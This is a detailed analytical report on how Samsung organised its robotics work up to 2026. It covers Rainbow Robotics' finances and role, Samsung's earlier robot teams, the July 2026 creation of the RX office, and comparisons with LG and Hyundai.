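Rainbow is growing quickly but remains small and unprofitable. *레인보우로보틱스, 3분기 매출 30%↑...영업손실 2.5배 확대* (진, 2026), citing the company's disclosure of 16 November, reports sales of 13.9 billion won for the third quarter of 2026, up 29.9 per cent on a year earlier. Samsung Electronics had a record operating profit in the same quarter, averaging more than 13.9 billion won every twenty minutes.

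| Rainbow Robotics | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | First nine months 2025 | First nine months 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (won) | about 10.7 billion | 13.9 billion | about 21.1 billion | 35.3 billion |
| Operating loss (won) | 0.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 4.2 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Loss as a share of sales | about 7% | about 13% | about 20% | about 15% |

Rainbow's loss widened, as headlines reported, but its sales grew faster. Over nine months, sales rose by two thirds and the loss by less than a third, so the company lost less on each won of sales than it had the year before. In the third quarter alone, it lost more on each won, but one quarter is weak evidence at a company this size, where a single large order can move the total.

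Rainbow began publishing its sales by type of robot in 2026. In the first nine months, mobile humanoids brought in 29.8 per cent of revenue, or roughly 10.5 billion won, and collaborative arms brought in 22.1 per cent. Both percentages had fallen since 2025. The biggest category was "other robots", at 41.6 per cent, up 13.9 percentage points. 진 presumed that it included four-legged robots and system integration (designing and installing complete automated systems for customers). If so, much of Rainbow's recent growth probably came from engineering work rather than from the humanoids that interest investors.

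Rainbow's domestic sales rose 73.5 per cent to 28.8 billion won and its exports rose 44.4 per cent to 6.5 billion, so the export share of sales fell from about 21 to 18 per cent. This is a little disappointing, because one of the original arguments for the deal was that Samsung's worldwide sales network would help Rainbow sell abroad.

Rainbow's shares rose 43 per cent in 14 trading days in November 2026 and passed 500,000 won, and Rainbow became the second most valuable company on KOSDAQ, according to 노 (2026), in *급락장 뚫고 코스닥 시총 2위···레인보우로보틱스 상승 동력은*. At that price the company was worth about 9.7 trillion won, around 200 times its annualised sales. Samsung's 35 per cent stake was worth about 3.4 trillion won, nearly ten times what it had cost. 노 attributed the rise to the approach of CES 2027 and to hopes of closer cooperation with Samsung and mass production of robots, but warned that Rainbow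 still had to produce earnings to match.

### The Synergy Council and Samsung's factories

When Samsung exercised its option, it also announced a joint body with Rainbow called the Synergy Council. Asia Business Daily listed its tasks as developing robot technology, planning business strategy and finding demand in overseas markets. Samsung was to contribute AI and software, and Rainbow robot hardware. Neither company appears to have published the council's membership or decisions, so its effect is hard to judge.

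Rainbow was expected to benefit early from the use of its robots in Samsung's factories. Samsung planned to automate manufacturing and logistics with Rainbow's collaborative arms, two-armed robots and mobile carriers, and AI would learn from the data they gathered on site. The Meritz note therefore predicted "captive" sales, meaning sales to other companies in the Samsung group. These orders would give Rainbow steady income and a demanding customer, but they wouldn't prove that customers outside the group wanted its robots.

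There is less evidence of robots in regular use. The Korea Times wrote in December 2024 that Samsung had reportedly tested the RB-Y1 in its chip production, and mentioned speculation that it would use the robot to make chips and home appliances. The newspaper did not name a plant. Rainbow's strong domestic growth since then could reflect orders from Samsung, but the sales figures don't identify the buyers. The Korea Times also suggested that Rainbow's technology might improve Ballie.

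Oh moved from Rainbow to Samsung. In August 2026, according to a ZDNet Korea headline, Rainbow recruited a technical executive from Samsung Electro-Mechanics to work on AI robot products.

### 1X Technologies and Skild AI

Samsung's other robot investments are minority stakes too small to give it control. 1X Technologies, which began in Norway and is now based in California, makes humanoids for homes. mt.co.kr named Samsung Electronics and OpenAI among 1X's investors. Samsung invested through its venture arm, Samsung NEXT, which joined a funding round of about $100 million in January 2024. The companies did not disclose how much Samsung contributed.

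Skild AI, based in Pittsburgh, is developing a robot foundation model. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Samsung Electronics was investing $10 million in the company and that the chipmaker Nvidia was investing $25 million. Samsung's reported investment, roughly 14 billion won, was about 4 per cent of what it had spent on Rainbow.

| Company | Investor | When | Amount | What Samsung gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
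| Rainbow Robotics | Samsung Electronics | 2023 to 2025 | 354.3 billion won | 35%, control of the board and an option on more shares |
| 1X Technologies | Samsung NEXT | January 2024 | Undisclosed share of a round of about $100 million | A minority stake |
| Skild AI | Samsung Electronics | Reported June 2025 | $10 million, according to Bloomberg | A minority stake |

Small stakes like these usually give the investor some information about how the start-up is doing, contact with its engineers and perhaps a place in the next funding round. They don't normally include a right to use the technology, and no technical exchange between Samsung and either company is publicly known.

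Samsung and 1X both use tendons in their robot hands. Cables pull the fingers, so the motors can sit further up the arm instead of inside the hand. mt.co.kr mentioned 1X's tendon-driven hands shortly after describing a similar mechanism under development at Samsung. The similarity is weak evidence that either company drew on the other's work, because Samsung's engineers were already using tendons in Roboray's legs in 2012, more than a decade before Samsung invested in 1X, and many other laboratories have built tendon-driven hands.

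Samsung said in 2026 that it would consider further investments and acquisitions that would speed up its robot development and commercialisation, AsiaOne reported.

### Rainbow's role since July 2026

Samsung said on its January 2026 earnings call that it planned to deliver "meaningful results" in humanoid robots that year. The Korea Times (2026) took this as a sign that Samsung would develop industrial robots faster by working with its subsidiary Rainbow. After Samsung created the RX office, it was less clear that its humanoid business would run through Rainbow, because Samsung now had a robot business of its own to build.

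Samsung and Rainbow may both sell robots. On the day Samsung announced the RX office, 이 (2026, not the Meritz analyst) described a probable "two-track" arrangement in the Electronic Times article *분산된 로봇 역량 결집…삼성전자, 로봇 기반 AI 자율공장 전환 가속*. Rainbow would continue to supply collaborative robots and humanoids, while the RX office developed a separate business and tried to supply robots to companies around the world. This was the newspaper's own analysis, and Samsung had not announced such a plan. The article also counted Rainbow among the scattered robot operations that had made it hard for Samsung to move quickly, which suggests that running two tracks could slow the company down.

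In the other interpretation, Rainbow has a smaller role. In August an unnamed industry official told mt.co.kr that Samsung, despite having acquired Rainbow, was understood to be concentrating more on developing its own technology. The official was passing on an impression, but it later gained some support. The prototype that Reuters' source described in November came from Samsung's own research hub in Seoul, and the source spoke of it as Samsung's robot.

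These two accounts are compatible, since one is mainly about who will sell robots and the other about who will develop the most advanced ones. 진's *레인보우로보틱스, 두 발 대신 바퀴 택했다* (November 2026) combines them, reporting that Rainbow was concentrating on wheeled mobile humanoids that customers could use immediately, while Samsung was responsible for more futuristic machines. The source was again an unnamed industry official, not either company. If this is right, it is a real change for Rainbow. In its January 2025 note, Meritz expected the company to show a prototype two-legged humanoid early that year, perhaps with a slight delay because of the takeover.

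The product figures make such a split plausible. Rainbow earns nearly a third of its revenue from mobile humanoids, and its American subsidiary had turned a profit with a "semi-humanoid" by August 2026, according to another ZDNet Korea headline. Rainbow is still losing money, so it has good reason to improve a robot it can sell now and leave the cost of developing legs and dexterous hands to Samsung, its much richer parent.

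Samsung has a financial reason to prefer this too. It would keep all the profit from a humanoid developed by the RX office, but only 35 per cent of the profit from one of Rainbow's. Rainbow's other shareholders have the opposite interest. Many seem to have bought shares hoping that Samsung's robot plans would make Rainbow rich. If Samsung's own humanoid can eventually do the RB-Y1's work, Samsung will be Rainbow's competitor as well as its largest shareholder.

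## The robot teams Samsung had before the RX office, 2021 to mid-2026

Besides Rainbow, Samsung Electronics had at least five robot teams of its own between 2021 and mid-2026, all in or close to the DX Division.

| Team | Start | Reported to | Task | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Business Team | Early 2021, as a task force | DX Division | Turn home robots and walking aids into products | Samsung reorganised it in May 2024; absent from lists of robot teams by July 2026 |
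| Robot centre in Samsung Research | Robot projects under way before 2021 | DX's chief technology officer | Long-term research | Joined the RX office |
| Robot developers in Global Technology Research | Unclear | DX Division | Robots for Samsung's factories | Due to join the RX office, according to a July 2026 report |
| Future Robotics Office | 31 December 2024 | The chief executive | Humanoids and their core technology | Joined the RX office |
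| InnoX Lab | 4 August 2025 | DX Division | Large projects across several units, including humanoid technology | Unclear |

### The Robot Business Team

Samsung set up a 12-person Robot Commercialisation Task Force in early 2021. Its job was to build prototypes and judge whether any could become products, according to Lim in *Samsung's 'Robot Business Team' Officially Launched*. On 12 December 2021, Samsung turned the task force into a permanent Robot Business Team in the reorganisation that created the DX Division under Han Jong-hee. An industry source quoted in KED Global's *Samsung launches merged set division as DX; robotics new growth driver* (2021) expected mass production of Bot Care, Bot Handy and a restaurant robot called Bot Serving to begin soon, but it did not.

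The team grew quickly, to about 130 people by May 2022, and planned to reach about 260 by the end of that year. But it had trouble recruiting inside Samsung, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics to Double Robot Business Team Workforce by Year-End*. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said employees worried about how moving to a new department would affect their performance reviews. The team reportedly still had no proper group for planning new businesses. It advertised outside the company for 19 kinds of job, including overseas sales and robot standards, and separately for people to run clinical research on medical robots. These jobs fit a team preparing to launch a product, in this case GEMS, which then missed its 2022 date.

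It is less clear how the team ended. Asia Business Daily reported that the DX Division reorganised its robot work in May 2024, though the same article misdates the change from task force to team by two years, to 2023. Also in May 2024, Samsung stopped its research on self-driving cars and moved the developers to robotics, according to a Business Korea report summarised in AutoTechInsight's *Samsung halts autonomous vehicle research*. The Robot Business Team's own developers probably went to Samsung Research.

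Asia Economy judged in its August 2025 article *Samsung Electronics Gathers Top Humanoid Experts in Future Robot Task Force* that the 2021 team had made no significant progress. That is fair to the home robots but a little harsh on the walking aid, which did eventually reach business customers as Bot Fit.

### Samsung Research and the factory engineers

Samsung Research is the DX Division's research and development organisation. It had been working on robots for several years when the Robot Business Team was founded. At CES 2021, its head at the time presented Bot Care and Bot Handy. According to Samsung, Yoon Janghyun has been both head of Samsung Research and the DX Division's chief technology officer since November 2025.

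In March 2023 Han described a division of labour in which Samsung Research worked on a robot platform alongside the Robot Business Team, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung's Han Jong-hee*. A platform here usually means shared software and hardware that engineers can reuse in different robots. Samsung's Global AI Center also worked on robotics under Daniel Lee, a robotics expert. When Lee stepped down in early 2023, the then chief technology officer took over the centre in addition to his other jobs, according to Asia Economy's *'AI Authority' Daniel Lee Steps Down*.

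Humanoid.guide's *Samsung reorganizes robotics teams for humanoid robots*, which summarises a July 2026 article in the Korea JoongAng Daily, credited Samsung Research's researchers with a robot that can assemble and insert objects that change shape, such as electrical cables. This is the most specific result to come out of Samsung Research. Inserting a cable is much harder than fitting a rigid circuit board, whose edges stay in roughly predictable positions once the robot has a firm grip on it. A cable bends as the robot moves it, so the plug at the end can point in a different direction each time.

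Global Technology Research (생산기술연구소, literally "production technology institute") develops manufacturing technology for Samsung's plants. 이 described its robot department as a way for Samsung to build manufacturing expertise, in contrast to the long-range work at Samsung Research. Samsung's factory engineers had worked on robots before, as the team that built Mahru III in 2007 was also at a manufacturing technology centre. In March 2026, when Samsung announced its plan for AI-driven factories, it quoted the head of Global Technology Research on factory automation.

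### The Future Robotics Office and Oh Jun-ho

Samsung announced the Future Robotics Office on 31 December 2024, the same day as its decision to take control of Rainbow. The office was to research future robots, including humanoids, and secure the core technology for them. Its first head was Oh Jun-ho, then 70, the founder of Rainbow and an emeritus professor at KAIST. He also became an adviser to Samsung.

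Oh was restarting humanoid research that Samsung had given up. According to a February 2025 interview with him in Asia Economy, Samsung had researched humanoids from 2008 but later stopped. That starting date is too late, since Mahru came before 2008, but the interruption probably mattered more. Twelve years after Roboray, Samsung had no newer humanoid of its own to show.

Samsung placed the office directly under its chief executive, but the reporting line became confusing within three months. Han, who was both a co-CEO and the head of DX, died in March 2025. Yang and Jin reported in *Samsung Elec appoints mobile chief as interim head* that Roh became acting head of DX on 1 April and that Jun Young-hyun, who runs the chip division, was left as the only chief executive. Roh did not become co-CEO until November. If the office did report to the chief executive in the intervening months, it reported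 to Jun. However, in July 2026 이 counted the office as part of DX, so it is unclear who supervised Oh for much of 2025.

The office was still looking for basic skills in August 2025, when it asked employees in other parts of Samsung to transfer and work on walking and whole-body control, manipulation, mechanical design, and middleware. Middleware is the software that carries data between a robot's sensors, its motors and the programs that make decisions. Earlier that year, Samsung had also moved in executives who had been running robot businesses elsewhere in the company.

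The Future Robotics Office's Future Robot AI Group became the RX office's Physical AI Lab, according to *Samsung Launches Dedicated 'Physical AI' Team… Internalizing Humanoid Control and Manipulation* (Shin, 2026). The lab's director, Koo Dong-han, had worked on wearable and walking robots at Hyundai Motor before he joined Samsung Research in 2020. Shin also listed a Hand Lab, which researches robot hands, among the RX office's units. The Future Robotics Office had been recruiting for manipulation and mechanical design, so the Hand Lab probably grew out of that work.

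Oh still led the Future Robotics Office on 25 February 2026, when he became president of the Korea AI & Robot Industry Association, a trade body with about 340 member companies. IFR reported that in his inaugural address he treated the appointment as Samsung's as much as his own. By July, according to Humanoid.guide, Samsung was expected to replace him. Roh then took charge of the merged organisation. 박's report of the announcement on 21 July names Roh, the strategy head Lee Dong-kun and two professors, but not Oh. Samsung doesn't seem to have said whether Oh left, retired or stayed on as an adviser.

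### The InnoX Lab

Roh's first new organisation as acting head of DX was the InnoX Lab, which opened on 4 August 2025. Its name combines "innovation" and "transformation". An internal notice, reported in Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics DX Establishes 'InnoX Lab' Dedicated to Company-wide AI*, gave it four jobs:

- extending the use of digital twins (detailed computer simulations of real factories or machines)
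- using AI to improve logistics
- automating manufacturing with physical AI
- developing core technology for humanoid robots

Unlike the older teams, the lab was meant to let managers pick people from any part of the division for each project and change the group as the project required. Work can start quickly this way because nobody has to set up a new department first, but the lab needs other teams to lend it their best engineers.

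The last of the four jobs was already the Future Robotics Office's main task. The office posted its own internal vacancies the day after the InnoX Lab opened, so two organisations with overlapping humanoid work were recruiting from the same pool of employees. Asia Economy expected them to cooperate closely. The InnoX Lab is not in 이's list of Samsung's scattered robot teams or in Humanoid.guide's list of the units that Samsung planned to merge, so it may have carried on with its digital twin and logistics work.

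### One robot hand, several teams

The teams' published tasks suggest how they might have shared the work if, in early 2026, Samsung had wanted a robot to plug a thin display cable into a phone's circuit board.

If Samsung built a robot to handle cables on a production line, Global Technology Research would know how the cables arrive at the bench, how hard a worker presses and how many seconds the line allows. The Future Robotics Office would design the hand, and Samsung Research would write the software that handles cables as they bend. Rainbow would supply the arms and the software that moves them. The InnoX Lab might build a digital twin of the bench so that engineers could practise without stopping production.

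If the plug misses its socket one time in twenty, the fingertips may be too slippery, the software may misjudge the cable's bend, the arm may stop half a millimetre short, or the tray may hold the cables at uneven angles. Finding the cause would take engineers from at least four teams. The repair can also cause new problems. If the hand designers choose softer fingertips, the cable will sit differently in the grip, and Samsung Research may have to collect new data and retrain its software. If they add a touch sensor, the hand gets heavier and Rainbow may have to adjust the arm.

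People who share a laboratory and a manager can go through this cycle many times in a month. When the work is split across several organisations, each round may have to wait for somebody else's schedule. A disagreement between Samsung Research and the factory engineers could go up to the head of DX before it reached someone with authority over both. Working with Rainbow is harder still, and merging Samsung's internal teams doesn't fix that, because Rainbow has its own board and outside shareholders and can't simply do free work for Samsung.

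### Did dispersion slow Samsung down?

이 wrote that the scattered structure made it hard for Samsung to act quickly in a fast-changing market, but he named no project that it had delayed. Verdict reported that Samsung wanted the new structure to reduce barriers between teams and speed up decisions, which implies that there had been barriers. The overlap between the Future Robotics Office and the InnoX Lab is the best specific evidence of a problem. Shin reported that Samsung's researchers tested some of their humanoid software on a Chinese robot, although Samsung already controlled Rainbow, a humanoid maker. This is weaker evidence, because they may just have wanted a cheap robot that was available immediately.

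The claim is weaker for the years before 2025. From the end of 2021, Samsung had a dedicated robot business team of 130 people, with plans to double it, but still missed the launch date for GEMS. The team reportedly struggled with recruitment and planning. Ballie's delays probably had more to do with the lack of a convincing use at an acceptable price. A merged team could have had all of these problems.

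Samsung's main Korean rivals had also started earlier or spent more. Lim wrote that LG Electronics had run a robot research institute since 2017 and was selling a restaurant serving robot by 2021. KED Global reported that Hyundai Motor Group agreed in December 2020 to pay $880 million for 80 per cent of Boston Dynamics. Samsung had stopped its humanoid research by then and did not buy a stake in Rainbow until 2023. Those decisions explain much of the gap, whatever effect its team structure had.

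The humanoid prototype is another reason not to blame dispersion too much. Reuters' source described a working one in November 2026, only about four months after the RX office opened. Samsung could hardly have designed and built it from nothing in that time, so the separate teams had probably done much of the work already. Dispersion seems likely to have slowed Samsung somewhat in 2025 and early 2026, but it doesn't explain the earlier failures well.

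이 acknowledged that separate teams also had an advantage, because they could deal with many different kinds of robot. A walking aid needs clinical research and must be safe for a frail person. A home robot has to be cheap, quiet and useful to people who haven't read the manual. A factory robot must be almost perfectly reliable, but trained staff can look after it. If one manager sets priorities for all of these, most of the engineers may go to the most fashionable robot, which in 2026 would be the humanoid.

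Samsung doesn't seem to want only humanoids. Mauro Porcini, the DX Division's chief design officer, said in September 2026 that robots could take many forms and that Samsung was looking at everything from humanoids to devices that move around homes and cars, as 권 reported. In December 2026, more than four months after the merger, 박미옥 of the Electronic Times reported that Samsung had formed a robot team for its chip plants. The plants are already highly automated, and Samsung wants robots to take over the tasks people still do. If that team belongs to the chip division rather than the RX office, Samsung has already started to spread its robot work out again.

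### What prompted the change in 2026

At CES in January 2026, Hyundai showed Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, moving heavy car parts. LG brought CLOiD, a humanoid whose eyes turn into hearts when someone praises it, and Chinese companies also showed humanoids. *삼성전자, 로봇 추격전 시동…첫 무대는 'CES 2027'* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung had no robot exhibit.

Samsung did present its new robot vacuum cleaner at the show, but it had no humanoid and did not bring Ballie. It held its event in a ballroom at the Wynn hotel, with AI in everyday life as the theme. The absence may have been partly deliberate, because Samsung's plans gave it less need of a robot that could entertain visitors. Roh said that January that the company was prioritizing robots to automate its own factories, and would move on to business customers and then consumers later.

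Samsung then examined how competitive its robot business was, and the RX office followed. 박 attributed this sequence to unnamed people in "the industry". The Korea JoongAng Daily article gave a similar account and added that Samsung's management diagnosis team had broadly reviewed the robot organisations before the planned merger. Such a team examines how well a business is run, which suggests that the review covered managers and structure as well as technology. Having two reports makes the review more believable, though both may rely on the same people. Neither report includes the review's findings. The review came after CES, but this doesn't prove that CES caused it.

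By July, Samsung had also recruited several senior executives from major global technology companies and advertised three kinds of robotics job to DX employees, according to the same Korea JoongAng Daily article. Lee Dong-kun, formerly of Hyundai Motor Group, joined Samsung before it announced the new robotics organisation, and was already a vice president in its planning team when it named him head of robot strategy.

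Roh gave a simpler reason in public, which was to turn early research into a business. He did not mention CES or a review, but a chief executive launching a new unit would be unlikely to say that rivals had embarrassed the company.

Journalists have suggested several other causes:

- **Weak profits.** TNW linked the new unit to falling earnings from phones and appliances. The DX Division did lose 800 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, on sales of 48 trillion, its first quarterly loss since its creation in 2021. The loss is a fact, but the link to the RX office is an inference. The quarter ended only three weeks before the announcement, by which time Samsung had probably been planning the merger for a while.
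- **Rivals' structures.** 박 pointed out that Hyundai's robot organisation reports to a vice chairman and LG's to its chief executive. Samsung may have copied them.
- **A change in the technology.** Chen (2026), in *Samsung consolidates robot teams and weighs standalone HX division*, connected the merger with a shift in humanoid competition towards robots that control themselves with AI. That would favour a combined team, because the software and the body have to develop together.
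- **The next step in a plan.** Financial News (2026) treated the RX office as a follow-up to the Rainbow takeover and the Future Robotics Office. 고 (2026), in *삼성전자, 5년 공들인 로봇사업 본격화···통합 컨트롤타워 띄웠다(종합)*, similarly saw a move from acquiring technology to selling it after five years of investment.

The last of these is closest to what Roh said, but it makes the process sound smoother than it was. Samsung had already announced a serious start on robots twice, with the Robot Business Team in 2021 and the Future Robotics Office in 2024. A planned next step wouldn't normally require reviewing the existing teams and replacing the man who had led the most important one for only eighteen months. The review and the contrast with rivals at CES probably explain why Samsung acted in the summer of 2026, but it had wanted to turn research into a business since the 12-person task force.

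## The founding of the RX office in July 2026: mandate and structure

Samsung announced the RX office on 21 July 2026, a day before its Galaxy Unpacked event in London. The company usually reorganises in late November or early December, and The Investor described the July change as a one-off devoted entirely to robotics.

According to Lee, Samsung said that it would:

- put its robot work under one organisation overseen by Roh
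- make the Seoul R&D Campus the main site and add offices and laboratories there
- build a Data Factory at Gumi to collect data from real industrial work
- set up research hubs in the United States, China and Japan
- appoint Lee Dong-kun to run a Robotics Strategy Team, bring in two professors and keep recruiting

Samsung said the office would "create differentiated robot experiences and new business opportunities", but the company doesn't seem to have named a product, a launch date or a sales target.

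The RX office has to turn research into products as well as do research, whereas the earlier Future Robotics Office's job was research. TNW was partly right that the new division gave Samsung's robot work a mandate it had previously lacked. The chief executive now also runs the office himself, but the direct line to him was not new, because Samsung had announced the same arrangement for the Future Robotics Office in 2024.

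### The three tasks

Samsung made the office responsible for medium- and long-term strategy, core technology and commercialisation. Kim described a structure in which the office would handle all three as one process.

Samsung had already settled one part of its robot strategy, which was to build robots for its own factories first and for consumers last. Deciding what to make and what to buy is harder. Park Soon-cheol, Samsung's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call that the company was learning to make core robot components itself and to design parts for its own robots, Financial News reported. He also spoke of investing in and working with promising Korean companies that make AI platforms for robots.

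Whether Samsung should buy actuators or develop its own depends heavily on how many robots it will build, so it needs a rough estimate before deciding. Samsung can buy an actuator today, but its engineers then have to design the arm around that actuator's size and weight. A custom actuator can fit better, but it takes time to develop and may require a new production line. Ten humanoids with 32 joints each, as many as Roboray had, would need about 320 actuators, which would hardly justify a production line, while a thousand humanoids would need about 32,000.

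이 expected the office's core technology work to concentrate on making manipulation more precise and versatile. These aims can conflict. A gripper shaped for one phone frame can place that frame very accurately, but the factory may have to replace the gripper when the next model arrives. A hand with several fingers can hold both frames, but it has more joints, and small errors in each can add up at the fingertips. One of the two professors, Kim Ui-kyum, designs hands that can turn an object after picking it up.

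Commercialisation is the work of turning a good prototype into a product that customers buy. Kwon included product planning in the office's job, which means deciding what a robot has to do, and at roughly what price, before the engineers finish it. For a factory robot, the planners would have to choose its task, speed and working hours, then arrange safety approval, spare parts and repairs. Ballie illustrates why this work matters.

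Starting in Samsung's own factories lets the RX office test robots without a sales force. Samsung doesn't seem to have said whether the factories will pay the office for the robots.

The three tasks do not include mass production. Financial News reported that the investment plan Samsung announced in June included a mass-production line for humanoids in the DX Division, but did not say who would run it.

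### Which teams joined

Newspapers agree that the Future Robotics Office joined the RX office. They differ on the rest.

| Team | In the RX office? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Future Robotics Office | Yes | Every detailed account includes it |
| Robot centre in Samsung Research | Yes | Reports in July and August include it |
| Robot developers in Global Technology Research | Probably | Included in July, missing from an August list |
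| "Robotics Business Team" | Unclear | Appears only in the August list |
| InnoX Lab | Apparently not | Not on any of the lists |
| Rainbow Robotics | No | Still a separate listed company |

In July, 고 wrote that Samsung had gathered organisations and staff from the Future Robotics Office, Samsung Research, Global Technology Research and elsewhere. An August article in mt.co.kr left out the factory engineers and added a Robotics Business Team, which is odd because Samsung had reorganised the team of that name in May 2024. Part of the team may have kept the name, or the newspaper may have used an old list. The factory engineers probably did join, since neither article claims to give a full list and the RX office would struggle to design robots for Samsung's production lines without them.

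The accounts also differ on how much of Samsung the merger covered. 김 wrote of capabilities scattered across the whole company, but 고 described a merger of teams within the DX Division. 고's description fits the known teams better, because all of them were in or close to DX.

The home appliance business, which sells Samsung's robot vacuum cleaners, does not appear in any of the lists. The RX office is responsible for turning robots into a business, but it therefore seems to have started without the only robots Samsung already sells widely to consumers.

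### The chain of command

Roh heads the RX office and is also the chief executive to whom it reports, which in practice removes a layer of management. If the hand researchers want a custom motor and the strategy team would rather buy one, Roh can decide without referring it to anyone else. According to 고, people in the industry considered this single line of decision-making more important than the merger of the teams.

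Having Roh run the office also removes a check, because a chief executive normally reviews a unit's plans and may replace its head if they go badly. Roh would be reviewing his own plans, so the board has to provide most of the outside scrutiny.

Five units below Roh are publicly known:

- The Robotics Strategy Team, under Lee Dong-kun, writes the long-term business road map.
- The robotics lab, under Kris Hauser, does research.
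- The Physical AI Lab works on movement control.
- The Hand Lab develops robot hands.
- The Robotics System Group works on actuators.

Reports of the July announcement mention only the Strategy Team. The other four became known later through interviews, news reports and Samsung's November promotions. The Hand Lab is older than the RX office. According to mt.co.kr, it had been part of the Future Robotics Office, where it did much of Samsung's work on robot hands.

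It isn't clear whether the Hand Lab and the Physical AI Lab report to Hauser or directly to Roh. No unit for product planning, sales or customer service is publicly known, although the office is supposed to handle commercialisation. The office may have one that Samsung hasn't mentioned. If it doesn't, the RX office is still closer to a research laboratory with a strategy team than to a business.

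### The Seoul campus and the hubs abroad

Samsung plans to move robotics staff from several other sites to its Seoul R&D Campus in Umyeon-dong, a neighbourhood of Seocho District in the south of the city. The researchers in Seoul will work with the Data Factory at Gumi, which is to send them data from industrial work to improve the robots' intelligence and control.

The overseas hubs were only a plan in July. Reuters reported, in the version that GDN Online carried, that Samsung "plans to establish" them. Quartz (2026) wrote that the new unit would establish hubs in the three countries, and 박 and The Investor also treated them as future sites. But Financial News wrote on the morning of the announcement that Samsung would "maintain" the hubs, and that evening it referred to "its research centers" in the same countries, as if they were already open.

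This may be partly a translation problem. Samsung also has general research centres in all three countries, so both versions could be true if it had not yet set up the robotics hubs. It might put a hub inside an existing centre, which would be quicker than opening a new one. The cities, opening dates and staff numbers don't seem to be public, and it is unclear whether any hub has opened since July.

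Samsung said that robotics is advancing quickly in these countries and that it wanted the hubs to give it access to their engineers and technology. It did not say what each hub would study. The United States would be a natural place to work on robot foundation models, and 1X and Skild AI are there. China has many makers of relatively cheap humanoids, and Japan is strong in industrial robots and precision gears.

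### Staff and money

Samsung has not published a headcount or a budget for the RX office. Several reports mention recruitment inside the company, but none gives the number of vacancies or of people who moved.

In the first recruitment drive, before the merger, the Future Robotics Office accepted applications from DX employees from late April until 8 May 2026 and held a session to explain its work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Ramps Up Robotics Talent Recruitment... Laying the Groundwork for Commercializing Robots*. mt.co.kr reported in August that Samsung had recently filled robotics jobs through an internal posting, possibly in a later drive.

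In July, 박 wrote, without naming a source, that Samsung had reportedly invited employees who worked on robot batteries and wireless charging to move to the RX office. The detail is plausible. Power supply matters much less in a short demonstration, but a robot that works an eight-hour shift has to carry enough energy, swap batteries or stop to charge, and each choice affects its weight and the layout of the factory.

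Samsung also plans to hire executive-level specialists in robot hardware, AI and software, Financial News reported. The only useful comparison for the RX office's size is the old Robot Business Team, which had about 130 people in May 2022. The office may well be larger, since it combines at least two teams and probably three.

Even less is known about the RX office's budget. The June investment plan, worth 2,655 trillion won (roughly $2 trillion), includes the humanoid production line, a smartphone factory and a centre for improving appliance production, among many other things. Financial News gave no separate figure for robots, and a production line would in any case be a different expense from the office's salaries and laboratories.

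### Samsung Electro-Mechanics, SDI and Display

Financial News predicted that the RX office would be a "control tower" for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Samsung SDI and Samsung Display. 박's article of 22 July gives this some support, as it mentions bringing together robot capabilities at group level. But neither report describes any formal power over the affiliates, and Lee's account of the announcement mentions only Samsung Electronics' own capabilities.

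The affiliates have useful technology to offer. Electro-Mechanics makes camera modules and sensors, which a humanoid needs to find objects and judge where its hands are. SolidStack, SDI's prototype solid-state battery, replaces the liquid electrolyte that carries charge in most batteries with a solid one. In principle this can make the battery safer and let it store more energy for its size, which would help a robot with limited space in its torso. An early humanoid may still have to use an ordinary battery.

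Samsung Display's role is less clear. It could make a screen for a robot's face or chest, but a factory robot doesn't especially need one. Financial News mentioned Samsung Display's factories as a source of training data, which may be more useful at first.

The RX office's authority over these companies is probably informal. Samsung Electronics is the largest shareholder in Electro-Mechanics and SDI, but both are listed companies and it owns well under half of each. Their directors have to consider the interests of the company and all its shareholders. Samsung Electronics controls Samsung Display, an unlisted subsidiary, but Samsung Display's own management and board would normally make its decisions, and the RX office has no known right to overrule them.

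If the RX office wanted SDI to make an unusually shaped battery to fit the chest of Samsung's humanoid, SDI would have to design the battery, test it and set aside part of a production line. For an order of 200 robots, it might reasonably refuse or ask a very high price. The office couldn't order SDI to lose money, but it could offer a larger order, pay some of the development cost or ask senior people in the group to encourage the project. SDI might also want to sell robot batteries to Samsung's competitors, which would give it a good reason not to design them around one customer.

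The "control tower" description still has some merit, because companies in a Korean business group often cooperate closely without formal orders, and a request from a Samsung Electronics chief executive would carry a lot of weight. The RX office could write common specifications, share its forecasts and tell each affiliate which parts it will need in two years. This coordination would be useful, but much weaker than control.

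### LG Electronics and Hyundai Motor Group

Of Samsung's two main Korean rivals, LG Electronics has the more similar arrangement. Its robot organisation reports to its chief executive, Ryu Jae-cheol, according to 박. LG is also building a "robot data factory" at its research campus in Yangjae-dong, close to Samsung's campus in Umyeon-dong. Samsung chose a working phone plant in Gumi instead. LG's researchers will find it easier to watch a robot fail and change its software the same day, while Samsung's should get data closer to real production.

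Hyundai Motor Group has divided its robot work among many companies. Chang Jae-hoon, a vice chairman, oversees the robot business, and in October 2026 the group added an "RX strategy team" to its Future Business Strategy Office. Hyundai's RX stands for "Robotics Everything", and the team has no connection with Samsung's RX office. 함 of the Korean site Insight said the team was in charge of robot business strategy, but Hyundai did not disclose its size or exact duties. 최 of iNews24 reported that unnamed people in the industry expected the team to coordinate investment and schedules across the group.

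| Job | Samsung | Hyundai Motor Group |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Robotics Strategy Team, inside the RX office | RX strategy team, separate from the robot developers |
| Humanoid | RX office | Boston Dynamics |
| Other robots | Rainbow Robotics and the appliance business, among others | Boston Dynamics and the Hyundai-Kia Robotics Lab |
| Actuators | Robotics System Group, inside the RX office | Hyundai Mobis |
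| Buying parts for mass production | No unit publicly known | Robotics parts purchasing office |
| Connecting robots to factory systems | Not clear | Hyundai AutoEver |

Samsung's structure is simpler than Hyundai's. The people who design Samsung's humanoid, its hands and its drive units all work for Roh, while at Hyundai a change to a joint in Atlas may need agreement between Boston Dynamics in the United States and Mobis in South Korea. Hyundai has a strategy team largely because the work is split between companies. Samsung would have a similar coordination problem if it came to depend on Rainbow, Electro-Mechanics and SDI.

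Hyundai, however, seems further along in preparing for production. In May 2026 it set up the parts purchasing office under So Hyun-sung, a former head of planning at its Beijing joint venture. It also hired Alpesh Patel from the consultancy McKinsey to oversee "software-defined factories", in which software connects machines, robots and production data. In September it opened a centre at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where Atlas practises sorting and moving car parts. Boston Dynamics plans to move the centre in 2027 to a site about ten times larger.

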